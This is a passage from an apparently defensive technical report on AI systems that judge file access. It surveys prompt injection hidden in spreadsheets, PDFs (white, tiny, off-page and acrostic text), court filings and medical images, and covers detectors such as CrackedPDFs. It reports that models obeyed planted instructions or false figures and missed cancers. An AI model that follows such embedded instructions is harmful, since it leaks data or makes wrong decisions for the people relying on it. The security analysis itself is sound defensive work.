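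| Examples of what is left out | Password-protected contents, audio, video, comments | For automatic labels: files that someone has open, attachments to list items |

Google's *View DLP content and rule size limits* gives a lower size limit, 25 MB, for Gmail messages and attachments. Microsoft administrators may have to switch on basic functions first. For example, SharePoint stores PDFs by default but doesn't process them for labelling, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Expands Sensitivity Labels to OneNote and Video Files* (2026).

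Microsoft charges a dollar per thousand images scanned, counting each page of a scanned PDF as one image. It scans only images that people upload after an administrator enables the option. In the earlier example of a scanned passport pasted into a Word document, Microsoft scans the picture if the file is in SharePoint, or if someone emails the file and the picture is among the 20 embedded images that the email scanner reads per file. For Teams messages and files on laptops, Microsoft lists only separate image files and image-only PDFs, so the same document can be blocked in SharePoint or email but pass in Teams or on a laptop.

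Laptop scanning also sends material to Microsoft's cloud, an exposure that TorchSight's design avoids. Scanning stops for the day once a device has used 1,024 MB, unless the administrator raises the limit.

When the software can't read a file, a rule that looks for sensitive content has nothing to match, and the file will often go through by default. Google warns that a rule "might not work" beyond its limits. In the Chrome browser, administrators can choose whether to allow or block files that go unchecked because they are password-protected or exceed 50 MB. Google's Drive documentation describes no general setting like this, although administrators can write rules for particular file types.

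Microsoft lets administrators set rules for files that its software fails to scan. *Help protect files that Endpoint Data Loss Prevention fails to scan* explains that they can block users from printing such a file, copying it to a USB device or network share, or uploading it to a restricted cloud service. Microsoft's email rules can also block messages with attachments that the software can't inspect. But administrators have to set these rules up, and the rules don't catch every kind of failure. When Microsoft announced an option to extend the rules to scans that time out or hit a capacity limit, it warned that alerts may increase because such failures had previously gone undetected. Its image-scanning documentation doesn't state whether a twenty-first picture in an emailed file counts as a failure.

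An administrator can avoid much of this by reversing the default and blocking external sharing of every file that lacks the label "public". A file that the scanner can't read then stays inside the company until someone labels it. This turns many potential false grants into false denials, and it would block every harmless video and old file that nobody has labelled yet. At Microsoft's limit of 100,000 automatic labels a day, labelling a backlog of ten million files would take 100 days. Microsoft planned to raise the limit to 500,000 in October 2026 (*Auto-labeling scale increase for SharePoint and OneDrive*), which would cut the time to 20 days.

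## Finding sensitive data in spreadsheets

A scanner that can open a workbook may still miss much of its contents. A cell that displays 140 may hold the formula =100*1.4, which reveals the cost and the markup. Comments attached to cells often stay out of view. People hide rows, columns and whole sheets to tidy a file before sharing it, and the recipient can usually unhide them in a couple of clicks. When a formula refers to another workbook, Excel normally saves the last values it fetched, so the file can contain figures from a workbook the recipient has no right to open.

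An access decision has to cover all of this, since anyone who receives the file also receives the hidden salary column.

### Three ways to show a workbook to a model

*FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about financial workbooks, uses the usual method of writing the cells out as text. The text includes hidden rows and columns but doesn't mark them as hidden. It also omits row numbers, column letters and the colour that distinguishes section headings from other rows.

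A picture of the sheet preserves the colours and layout but leaves out whatever the screen doesn't show. With code tools, a model can also run small programs that open the file and output information about it. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, gives models a read-only tool that displays both formulas and their results.

| | Cell text | Picture | Code tools |
|---|---|---|---|
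| Formulas | Results only | Results only | Available |
| Hidden rows and columns | Included but unmarked | Missing | Available, along with the fact that they are hidden |
| Comments | Usually missing | Only if open on screen | Available |
| Colour and layout | Missing | Included | Partly available |
| Row 9,000 of a long sheet | Included if the text isn't cut off | Missing unless someone captures that part | Available |

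"Available" means that the model can find the item if it looks. An operator knows in advance what the model will receive as text or a picture, but what it receives through code tools depends on how thoroughly it searches.

Long sheets also need some kind of summary, and *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to produce it. Software reads every value and formula, with cell references given relative to the formula's own cell. A formula copied down a column then looks identical in every row, so the software can treat E2 to E910 as one list. It then finds the columns the formula uses, along with other long columns that hold a single type of data, and groups neighbouring columns of similar height into tables. This suits a financial model, but a column of free-text notes also holds a single type of data, and describing it as "text" would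 not reveal that a few of the notes are medical.

### Judging a column by its neighbours

A column of addresses might list shops or patients, and the values alone may not show which. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) splits detection into two steps. First, a model uses a column's name and five of its values to pick one of 27 types of personal data or "none". If it picks a type, a model then uses all the table's headings and five sample rows to decide whether the column is sensitive in that setting.

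They tested this on 66 real tables from GitTables, a public collection, and labelled all 2,061 columns by hand. The comparison included Google's commercial detector and Presidio, the open-source tool from the previous section, both of which treat every column of a listed type as sensitive. The test evaluated sensitivity labels and did not involve a requester or an access decision.

| System | Sensitive columns found, type only | Flags that were correct, type only | Sensitive columns found, with context | Flags that were correct, with context |
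|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's detector | 63% | 53% | – | – |
| Presidio | 62% | 52% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 86% | 63% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94% | 49% | 81% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 74% | 87% | 75% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97% | 57% | 94% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, then GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 86% | 90% |

For every 100 sensitive columns, Qwen3 14B with context finds 94 and raises about 35 false alarms, while Google's detector finds 63 and raises about 56. Qwen3 14B needs only 11.4 gigabytes of graphics memory. GPT-4o-mini finds no more sensitive columns than Google's detector, but its flags are nearly always right.

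The second step mostly removes false alarms, but it sometimes causes a model to miss more sensitive columns. Gemma 3 missed 6% of them before it was given the context and 19% afterwards. If the labels control sharing, those extra misses can lead to false grants. Most of the models also recognised generic identification numbers but then dismissed them as harmless, although anyone with the staff list can identify a person from an employee number.

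Some models did nearly as well without the first step, when they were given the whole table at once. Qwen3 14B found 89% of the sensitive columns this way instead of 94%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

When to run such a check may depend on its speed. Qwen3 14B took 1.6 seconds per column, compared with 0.16 for Google's detector. At that rate, Qwen3 would need more than six minutes to check a workbook with 12 sheets of 20 columns each, which is fine for labelling files overnight but slow for someone waiting to open one.

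### Adding the written policy

Some data is sensitive for reasons that no list of personal data types covers. A hospital's coordinates, for example, are harmless in most countries but dangerous to publish in a war zone. For such cases, Telkamp and Hulsebos used software to retrieve the relevant country's data-sharing rules, or a default set if none existed. The model then judged the table against those rules and cited the passage it relied on.

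The test used 23 tables of the kind that aid agencies exchange. Nine were synthetic tables with sensitive data, and 14 were real tables without any. However, the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of tables only if 15 tables, rather than 14, had no sensitive data.

Without the rules, none of the five models missed a sensitive table, but each flagged at least seven harmless ones, and Gemma 2 flagged every table it saw. With the rules, false alarms fell from ten to four for GPT-4o-mini and from seven to five for Qwen3 14B, but rose from eight to nine for Gemma 3. Qwen3 8B's fell from seven to two, but it missed two of the nine sensitive tables. Telkamp and Hulsebos write that the rules consistently improve precision, but Gemma 3's precision fell. Qwen3 8B's two missed tables are probably more serious.

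These numbers are very small, and the perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look because the experts labelled 70 of 100 columns in the sensitive tables as sensitive, and a model got credit for a table if it flagged any one column. A payroll file with a single revealing column would be a harder test. Two humanitarian data experts did find the models' explanations accurate and useful, and a reviewer can at least check a cited rule.

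### The ranking depends on the test data

*Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann, 2025) compares GPT-4o with Presidio and with CASSED, a small language model trained to classify columns. CASSED receives one column's name and some of its values. GPT-4o also received the dataset's title and description, the names of the other columns, and the column's ten most frequent values. Each system classified whether the column contained personal data. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance.

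| Test data | Columns | Presidio | CASSED | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSSI, mostly synthetic | 6,272 | 79.1% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| 13 datasets from Kaggle | 246 | 29.9% | 48.1% | 91.0% |
| 20 datasets from OpenML | 258 | 51.8% | 53.5% | 96.8% |
| Hospital records (MIMIC) | 163 | 66.7% | 71.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o performed worst on the first dataset but best on the other three. CASSED had been trained on DeSSI, and on other datasets it missed even a column headed "Email Address". Agisha Ntwali and colleagues suspect that CASSED had overfitted, or learned the quirks of one dataset.

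GPT-4o has the highest reported overall average, which gives the four datasets equal weight. DeSSI supplies 90% of the columns, so pooling them all would put CASSED far ahead, with about 96% of columns correct compared with 79% for GPT-4o. Neither average predicts much about how accurate either model would be on a company's own files.

GPT-4o also had some advantage on the middle two sets, which are well-known public datasets that may have been in its training data. One of the researchers labelled them using a broad reading of European privacy law, under which a cabin number on the *Titanic* is personal data. Presidio looks for a fixed list of items, so it was unlikely to match those labels, which may be why it did worse than chance on Kaggle. The hospital records are the only set that is certainly real, so 85% is probably the best guide here. The researchers consider the share of missed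 personal data too high for practical use.

Many columns in DeSSI were given random or misleading names, and GPT-4o handled them poorly. It classified a column of email addresses as non-personal when the heading was a meaningless string of letters. Accurate, informative context helps a model, but a workbook called "Copy of Q3 final (2)" on a shared drive has no description, and anyone who can edit it can rename its columns.

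### What five rows can show

Both studies judge a column from a handful of values. This is enough when the values are all of one kind, such as five phone numbers from a column of phone numbers. Even if only half the cells contained phone numbers, a random sample of five would miss them all 3% of the time.

Finding a few sensitive entries among many harmless ones is a different task. Suppose that a customer-service log has 10,000 rows, and that 50 entries in its "Notes" column mention a customer's illness. (The log is invented.) The chance that five random rows include none of the 50 is

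$$\frac{9950}{10000}\times\frac{9949}{9999}\times\frac{9948}{9998}\times\frac{9947}{9997}\times\frac{9946}{9996}\approx 0.975.$$

In 97.5% of samples, all five notes the judge sees are harmless, so it has no reason to restrict the file. A more capable model would do no better with these samples, because they contain none of the medical notes. The sample would need about 580 rows to have a 95% chance of including at least one medical note.

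Taking the ten most frequent values, as in the GPT-4o study, gives odd results on such a column. If the medical notes all differ and the other 9,950 entries all read "resolved", the ten values will include nine of the medical notes. If staff instead fill those other entries from a dozen stock phrases and use each often, the ten values will include no medical notes.

Reading only the top rows can miss sensitive data further down. OpenAI's file system, which parses up to the first 1,000 rows of a sheet, would almost certainly catch at least one of the 50 medical notes if they were scattered at random, but it would catch none if the log were sorted oldest first and all the notes were from last month. Someone trying to get the file past the check could also reorder the rows to put the notes beyond that limit.

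Pattern-matching software would miss an illness described in ordinary words, so the model would have to read every note in the column. At 20 tokens each, 10,000 notes come to 200,000 tokens, which is reasonable for one important file but expensive to repeat for every file in a company.

### How well models handle real workbooks

A model with code tools can inspect everything in a spreadsheet, but it may not do so. Two benchmarks from 2026 give some indication of whether models do, although neither tests access decisions or the detection of sensitive data.

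*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* has 321 tasks in finance and accounting, with an average of 11.8 sheets per workbook. The most relevant are the 100 debugging tasks, whose workbooks average 21 sheets. Experts planted errors in these workbooks, and the model had to find and repair them without knowing what or where they were. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, corrected about half of the affected cells on average but got only 12% of the workbooks entirely right. It succeeded on 34.89% of all 321 tasks. Another Claude system analyzed its failures and found that it most often inspected too little of the workbook or chose the wrong cells.

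The 12% figure greatly underestimates how often a model would check a workbook properly, because repairing a formula is harder than noticing a salary. The kind of failure is more worrying than the rate, since a judge that stops looking after six sheets will approve a workbook with payroll data on the seventh.

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0 and uses it to test newer models on 101 tasks that start with only the inputs and instructions. The best system, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool, passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, a workbook had to give the right answers and meet most of a long list of professional standards. When only the answers counted, the top score on tasks of medium difficulty or above was 59%.

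Poeltl and colleagues graded the workbooks in a way that is closer to an access judge's work. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inspected each finished workbook and decided whether it met written criteria, such as having no typed-in numbers inside formulas. Experts checked 1,152 of its decisions across 12 workbooks. The model missed 11.1% of the violations they found and wrongly reported a violation on 1.82% of the criteria that were met. On small examples made to test one criterion at a time, it had missed 3.4% of violations.

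A judge of access requests would have to apply less familiar criteria, and people would sometimes try to fool it, but these results suggest that a strong model can apply written rules to a real workbook fairly well. They also suggest that clean test examples make the model look better than it is. Where the two models disagreed, the more expensive one, Claude Fable 5.1, tended to be stricter, so better models may avoid some of the misses.

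### A workbook that argues its own case

The supplier of a workbook can write anything in it. ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026) describes an informal test by a software developer. Three invented cloud companies each supplied a price list in Excel, and Claude had to use code tools to pick the cheapest company. The developer controlled only the most expensive company's workbook.

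The first attempt added hidden instructions and an invented European regulation to that workbook. Claude Sonnet 5, on a low-effort setting, ignored them, chose the right supplier and warned the user. The second attempt added only a false exchange rate, with no instructions. Sonnet used that rate and chose the expensive supplier, and so did Claude Opus 5 on its highest setting.

The developer then added a safety scan, in which a model looked for signs of manipulation before the comparison began. Sonnet passed the altered workbook as safe. Opus caught it, but passed a later version that still changed the outcome. The article shows that such an attack can work on mid-2026 models, but gives no success rates.

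A scan for instructions in a file is unlikely to flag a false exchange rate, because the rate isn't an instruction. A model that needs the rate to compare amounts cannot know it from training, so it uses the one in the file. An access judge needs similar facts, such as whether the figures in a workbook have already been published, and the workbook's author can write that they have even if it's false. The operator should get these facts from a source that the file's author cannot edit.

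The required answer format also mattered. The developer had asked for results only, in a fixed structure. Opus usually added a note about the exchange rate anyway, while Sonnet mostly kept to the format. A judge that may answer only "allow" or "deny" cannot give such a warning, so its answer format should include a field for doubts.

An older experiment shows that the way a model reads a table affects how easily text in the table can manipulate it. In *StruPhantom*, Feng and Pan (2025) placed hostile text in random cells of the *Titanic* passenger list and gave the list to assistants built on four models. The attacker, who could edit cells and read the replies but had no access to the models' weights, tried to make the assistant show a link, repeat a sentence or produce unrelated code. With Excel files, the assistants showed the link 34% of the time when the text was hand-written and 70%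 of the time when an automated search had refined it.

Each model ran in two kinds of assistant. One filtered the table with code and passed the results to the model. The other retrieved the entries closest in meaning to the user's question. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refined text made the first kind show the link 12.5% of the time and the second kind 93.75% of the time. The other three models were also more vulnerable to this attack with retrieval, though by smaller margins. The likely reason is that the code passed on less of the hostile text. These models are long out of date, so the rates are not current, but the comparison between the two designs may still hold.

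### The software that opens the file

Hostile text in a spreadsheet can cause more harm when the assistant reading it can also edit the workbook. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, an overview by the security company PromptArmor, reports two cases that the company itself documented, in Claude for Excel and Ramp's Sheets AI. In each, text in an imported dataset led the assistant to insert a formula that sent confidential financial data to an outside address. Ramp resolved its case in March 2026, and Anthropic improved the screen on which users approve such changes. A judge does not need to edit the workbook, so the operator can give it read-only tools.

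Flaws in Excel itself can also expose data. In March 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-26144, that could let an attacker extract information over a network. According to TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026), a malicious workbook could trigger the flaw when someone merely viewed it in the preview pane. *CVE-2026-26144*, a summary by the software vendor Action1, also cites Microsoft's warning that its AI assistant, Copilot, might send out data without the user doing anything.

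Assessments of the flaw's severity differ. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144* (2026), a public copy of Microsoft's advisory, rates it critical. In the fuller record at GCVE (2026), Microsoft scores it 7.5 out of 10 and assumes an attack needs no action by the user, while the US National Vulnerability Database scores it 4.7 and assumes an attack needs some. The day after the fix came out, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation.

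An access judge has to open files before anyone has decided they are safe. The program that opens them should therefore have current security updates, no network connection and no access to other files.

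## Hidden text in PDFs and court filings

Like a workbook with hidden rows, a PDF can contain text that readers can't see. The file stores each piece of text with its font, size, colour and position, which a PDF viewer uses to draw the page. Extraction software often keeps only the characters, so a white sentence on a white page is invisible to a person but reaches the model as ordinary text. Text can also be hidden by making it tiny, placing it beyond the edge of the page or using a setting that stops viewers from drawing it.

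A doctored font can cause a different mismatch by linking stored characters to the wrong shapes, so that the page shows one word and the text layer contains another. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) cites as a precedent *PDF Mirage*, a 2017 paper about deceiving online services that read PDFs.

A human reviewer and a model can therefore see different content in the same file. If an employee tries to email out a confidential contract whose text layer contains a lunch menu, a scanner that reads only the text layer, as TorchSight does, would probably label it safe. An outsider could submit a dull-looking page with hidden text telling the model that the file is cleared for release. The mismatch can also be accidental. If someone covers the names in a report with black boxes but leaves the text underneath, a judge that looks only at the page could approve a file from which the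 recipient can copy every name.

### Connecticut: instructions that no model read

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* in Connecticut's Superior Court. The document contained instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing it to agree with the filing and help undo an earlier ruling by the clerk. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, someone at the court noticed that the document had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings.

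Judge Walter Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain the hidden text, and the plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a SpongeBob video. The plaintiff called the original text an audit of whether the court used AI. It would have been a poor audit because it would not have detected a model that read the instruction but did not follow it.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling. Spader sanctioned the plaintiff for the attempt anyway, because the instruction was meant for any AI tool that readers, including the other side's lawyers, might use. He compared it to a private message to the judge that the opponent cannot see or answer. The plaintiff can continue the case but must now file on paper.

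The case doesn't show whether hidden instructions work, because no model at the court had a chance to follow them. 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked about hidden text, replied that it had noticed and ignored it. But 404 Media tried this only once and didn't test a copy of the motion without the hidden text, and a model's account of what influenced it isn't reliable.

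The court found the hidden text because the text left a visible gap. Text beyond the edge of the page, or squeezed between two printed lines, would not have left a gap.

### Parauapebas: instructions that software stopped

Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and their staff analyse filings and draft decisions. In Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, a farm worker sued his employer for overtime and other payments. His two lawyers used white text in the opening petition to instruct any AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other command it received.

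AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces a statement by the regional court that developed the tool. Galileu detected the hidden passage, alerted the user and kept the passage out of its own processing. The judge then examined the text himself before deciding what to do. (A law firm's commentary on Mondaq goes further and describes the model as never having seen the document, but the court's statement covers only the hidden part.)

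On 12 May 2026, the judge fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about R$84,250 or US$16,000. The state bar suspended them for 30 days. O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that the lawyers say they aimed the command at AI used by the employer's lawyers and never tried to manipulate a judge. The command's wording partly supports them, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the judge held that the text targeted the employer's tools or the court's.

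The employer's AI probably never had the chance to follow the hidden instruction either. The employer was in default, meaning it had not answered the claim, according to an article published by OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso state bar association. The judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings and did not punish the worker, who won part of his claim.

Galileu's design is also sensible for an access judge. A reviewer who receives the hidden passage itself can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, so deferral takes little of the reviewer's time. But one detection isn't enough to calculate a detection rate. That would require knowing how many hidden passages Galileu missed, and missed passages don't lead to fines or news reports. Calculating the false-alarm rate would require knowing how many innocent filings it flagged.

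Later Brazilian cases have the same limitation. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports fines totalling R$32,800 for a lawyer in the state of Paraíba over suspected manipulation of AI. Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that a Supreme Court justice fined another lawyer R$5,000. These cases suggest that the tactic is spreading or that courts have started looking for it.

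The Mondaq commentary also describes a successful attack on a legal tool without such screening. In December 2025, PromptArmor's researchers hid text in a document, disguised as a quotation from a witness, and asked vLex's assistant Vincent to list the document's quotations. Vincent reproduced the text, which made a fake login screen appear over the chat. vLex has since fixed the flaw. Vincent was doing its assigned task when it copied the text, and the damage came from software that displayed whatever the model wrote. An access judge that outputs only a verdict and a plain-text reason avoids that danger, though hidden text could still change the verdict.

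### How models answer when the file contains orders

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, measured whether models obey such text. They gave six models PDFs containing exam questions as simple as 1 + 2, with an instruction at the top to skip the question and give a particular answer. The instruction was in white text in some files and in visible black text in others.

Seven of the single-question conditions included an instruction to give a specific wrong answer, which sometimes wasn't among the options. The table shows how many times each model gave that answer.

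| Model | White text obeyed | Black text obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| o3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Guo and colleagues describe the three reasoning models (R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) as robust to white text, but R1, at least, probably never received it from the software that converted the PDF. R1 obeyed most of the instructions in black text and none of the same instructions in white. If the extracted text had included the white instructions, R1 would have had no obvious reason to treat them differently. The software may have missed them because it read the text off an image of the page. In a side check with screenshots of two files, none of the models could see the white text.

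If so, a company could lose this protection without changing its model. With a new file converter that reads the text layer, R1 would receive the instructions in white text and might follow them as readily as those in black. Only o3 ignored all the black instructions, which it had almost certainly received.

The researchers also tested a prompt that warned the model to disregard instructions in the PDF that would lead to wrong answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then answered every question correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed instructions in black text on the true-or-false question. The researchers did not try rewriting the hidden text to get around the warning, as a determined attacker would.

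The sample is small, with one answer reported per condition, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The table above leaves out files with two questions because some of their runs were probably mixed up. In one row, DeepSeek-V3 answers "Z" to a file with no inserted instruction, although the options run from A to D.

An arithmetic task may also understate the problem, because a model can check for itself that 1 + 2 is 3, but not whether a contract has been cleared for release. Peer review is a closer comparison, because a paper's author controls the file and benefits from a favourable verdict. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite two studies of hidden text in papers under review, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* and *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*. According to their summary, the studies show that hidden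 instructions can change a model's scores, decisions and written comments.

### A controlled test of detectors

An operator could try to detect the hidden text before the judge reads the file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built *CrackedPDFs* to test this. They used a program to generate 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts, from 14 templates, then produced 9,774 files with hidden instructions and 19,548 harmless ones. Many of the harmless files were matched confounders, which are variants of the same base documents meant to stop a detector from succeeding just by recognising traces of the generator.

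The hidden instructions included orders to leak data, misuse tools and slant a summary. The researchers varied where they put the text (off the page, near the margin or within it) and how they hid it (white, low-contrast, tiny or undrawn). Some files hid an instruction in subtler ways, such as splitting it into fragments or spelling it out as an acrostic.

To validate each file, they extracted the text in at least two of three ways: reading the PDF's contents directly, using pdfplumber, or using pypdf. They also rendered the page and ran optical character recognition (OCR) on the image to check that the instruction wasn't visible.

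The test set had 973 files with hidden instructions and 1,946 without.

| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's classifier, given the extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression on the PDF's structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a stronger learning method, on the PDF's structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of structure and text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency classifier on the text | 1.000 |

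A program that flagged every file would score 0.5 on this set, so logistic regression was practically useless. PromptGuard scored even lower, but it flagged too few files instead of too many. It found only 25% of the hidden instructions and, judging from its scores, flagged about 2% of the harmless files. Text classifiers are at a disadvantage here because a sentence is often suspicious only because someone hid it. A sentence such as "This file is cleared for release" looks ordinary once extraction has discarded its colour and position.

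The word-frequency classifier's perfect score is the least trustworthy result, because the classifier relied partly on fixed marker words that the generator had put around each hidden instruction. Classifiers of diplomatic cables relied on printed classification marks in a similar way. The researchers removed the markers from the hybrid detector's input and don't treat the perfect score as a real result.

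The hybrid missed two of the 973 hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the harmless files, or 4%. On the hidden instructions and their matched confounders alone, its accuracy was 95.9%, or about 80 errors, so nearly all of the false alarms were confounders. It flagged about 8% of the confounders and almost none of the other harmless files. In an office, the number of false alarms would depend on how many ordinary PDFs resemble the confounders. At the overall rate of 4%, an office where one PDF in 1,000 had a hidden instruction would get about 40 false alarms for each hidden instruction detected.

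Results also varied with the type of concealment. In stress tests on types held out from training, the hybrid did well on several but failed on acrostics, where it scored the file with the hidden instruction above its harmless counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. With microglyphs, another way of disguising text, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 score against the full set of harmless files because its cut-off didn't work for an unfamiliar type.

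*CrackedPDFs* doesn't test whether any model follows the hidden instructions, so the types that evade detection may not be the dangerous ones. A model might never recognize an acrostic, let alone follow it. The benchmark also excludes scanned documents and attackers who adapt to the detector, and one program produced all the hidden text, so 0.960 is probably the highest score to expect on a company's real files.

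### Comparing the text with the page

*CrackedPDFs* validates its files with a check that could also serve as a more direct defence. Software renders each page, reads the picture with OCR and looks for words in the text layer that don't appear in the picture. Thienpreecha and Subramanian name PhantomLint as the closest earlier work. It checks PDFs and web pages for this kind of difference between what a model receives and what a person sees. *CrackedPDFs* uses the comparison only to validate samples, so the paper's error rates don't apply to the comparison as a defence.

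In principle, the comparison catches white, tiny, undrawn and off-page text without having to recognise an instruction. It would also catch the names under the black boxes. The reverse comparison, which looks for words on the page that are missing from the text layer, would catch the contract with a lunch menu in its text layer.

The check cannot catch anything that both versions contain, such as an acrostic or a false statement, in ordinary black print, that the file is public. PDF programs sometimes extract different content from the same file, so the check has to use the same extraction software as the model. Otherwise, the model may receive text that was never checked.

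Many harmless files would also fail a strict comparison. Scanning software often makes a scan searchable by laying invisible text over the picture, and that text contains recognition errors. A rule against invisible text would flag all such scans. Comparing the invisible words with the visible ones is better, but the check's own OCR makes mistakes too, especially with handwriting, small print and tables. Some old PDFs lack the information needed to turn their characters into readable text, so their text layers are gibberish.

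The check therefore needs some tolerance, which an attacker can exploit. If OCR misreads 1% of words, a 500-word page with nothing hidden will have about five mismatches, and the hidden phrase "cleared for release" would add only three. Looking for consecutive mismatches works better. If errors were independent, the chance of a run of three starting at any given word would be one in a million, so about one page in 2,000 would contain one. Real errors cluster around smudges and stamps, so false alarms would be more common than that.

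The operator could instead discard the text layer and give the judge only the rendered page. White text then never reaches the model, as in the screenshot check by Guo and colleagues. But small print may become illegible when software shrinks the page, and the judge no longer receives hidden text that the recipient could still extract. The operator can fix the second problem by releasing the page images instead of the original file, so that the recipient gets only what the judge received. The recipient then can't search the text, and blind readers lose the text their screen readers need.

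Connecticut's order to file on paper has a similar effect, since white text doesn't show up when printed. The plaintiff pointed out to 404 Media that light grey text might still remain in the court's scans, where software could read it.

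## Instructions written inside images

If the judge sees only a picture of each page, it can't read white text on a white background, but it can still read words that are visible in the picture. Someone can write "approved for external release" in the corner of a whiteboard before photographing it, or print on a scan an instruction for any AI to allow the request. The operator can't avoid this by choosing a model that ignores text in pictures, because that model couldn't read scanned contracts.

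A model that can read an instruction in a picture may also follow it, because the picture and the operator's question reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks which tokens the model should treat as instructions. Databases have a similar problem, which programmers solve with parameterised queries. These send the command and the user's data separately, so the data can't become part of the command. Language models have no clean equivalent, according to the 2026 prompt injection entry by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, as reported in Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026).

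A filter that searches typed messages for hostile instructions will miss those written inside an image if the judge is the first program to read the image. The filter compares strings of characters, and the image contains only pixel values until a program extracts the text.

### Cancer images with printed instructions

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested whether a short instruction could override what a medical image shows (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, *Nature Communications*, 2025). They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers: three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. The models had to describe each image and fill in a short form.

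The added instruction told the model to name the organ but report that it looked healthy. The researchers typed the instruction into the prompt, printed it next to the medical image, or printed it on a separate image that they sent just before the medical image. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Cancer missed, no instruction (54 answers each) | Cancer missed, with instruction | Answers with instruction |
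|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 162 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 162 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 104 |

(The last column adds up to 509, although the paper's abstract counts 594 attacks.)

Reka Core had the highest miss rate with the instruction, but it also missed the most cancers without it. If the instruction never helped a model find a cancer, it stopped GPT-4o and Reka Core from reporting about 86% of the cancers they would otherwise have reported, and the two Claude models from reporting about half.

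The figures combine all three placements of the instructions, so they don't measure the effect of words in the picture alone. Clusmann and colleagues report that typed instructions and instructions printed beside the image were both harmful in almost all cases, though Claude 3.5 was less affected. Instructions on the preceding image did less harm.

The scoring was also lenient, because the researchers counted an answer as harmless if the model wrote that it had ignored the abnormality as instructed. In a judge that can answer only "allow" or "deny", the same behaviour would be a false grant.

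In some versions, the instruction was in dark grey on a nearly black background, or in tiny type. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed these instructions about as often as the obvious ones. With the dark grey text, the miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5. The 14% is lower than Claude 3's rate with no instruction, which suggests that these smaller comparisons are noisy. The Claude models may have failed to read the faint text. If so, a later model that reads faint text better could be easier to attack this way.

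Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences:

- a sentence reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards
- a second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content in the image and correct the first answer if necessary
- both together

None of the defenses worked for Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical reminder reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%. Some of the remaining successes were probably cancers that the model would have missed anyway, since it missed 17% without an injected instruction. The second model was a weak safeguard because it received the same image and could follow the same instruction.

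### False statements instead of orders

The four models in that study date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, ran a similar test on surgical video in February 2026. Two researchers from the earlier study took part. The newest model they tested was the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results don't show how models released in 2026 behave.

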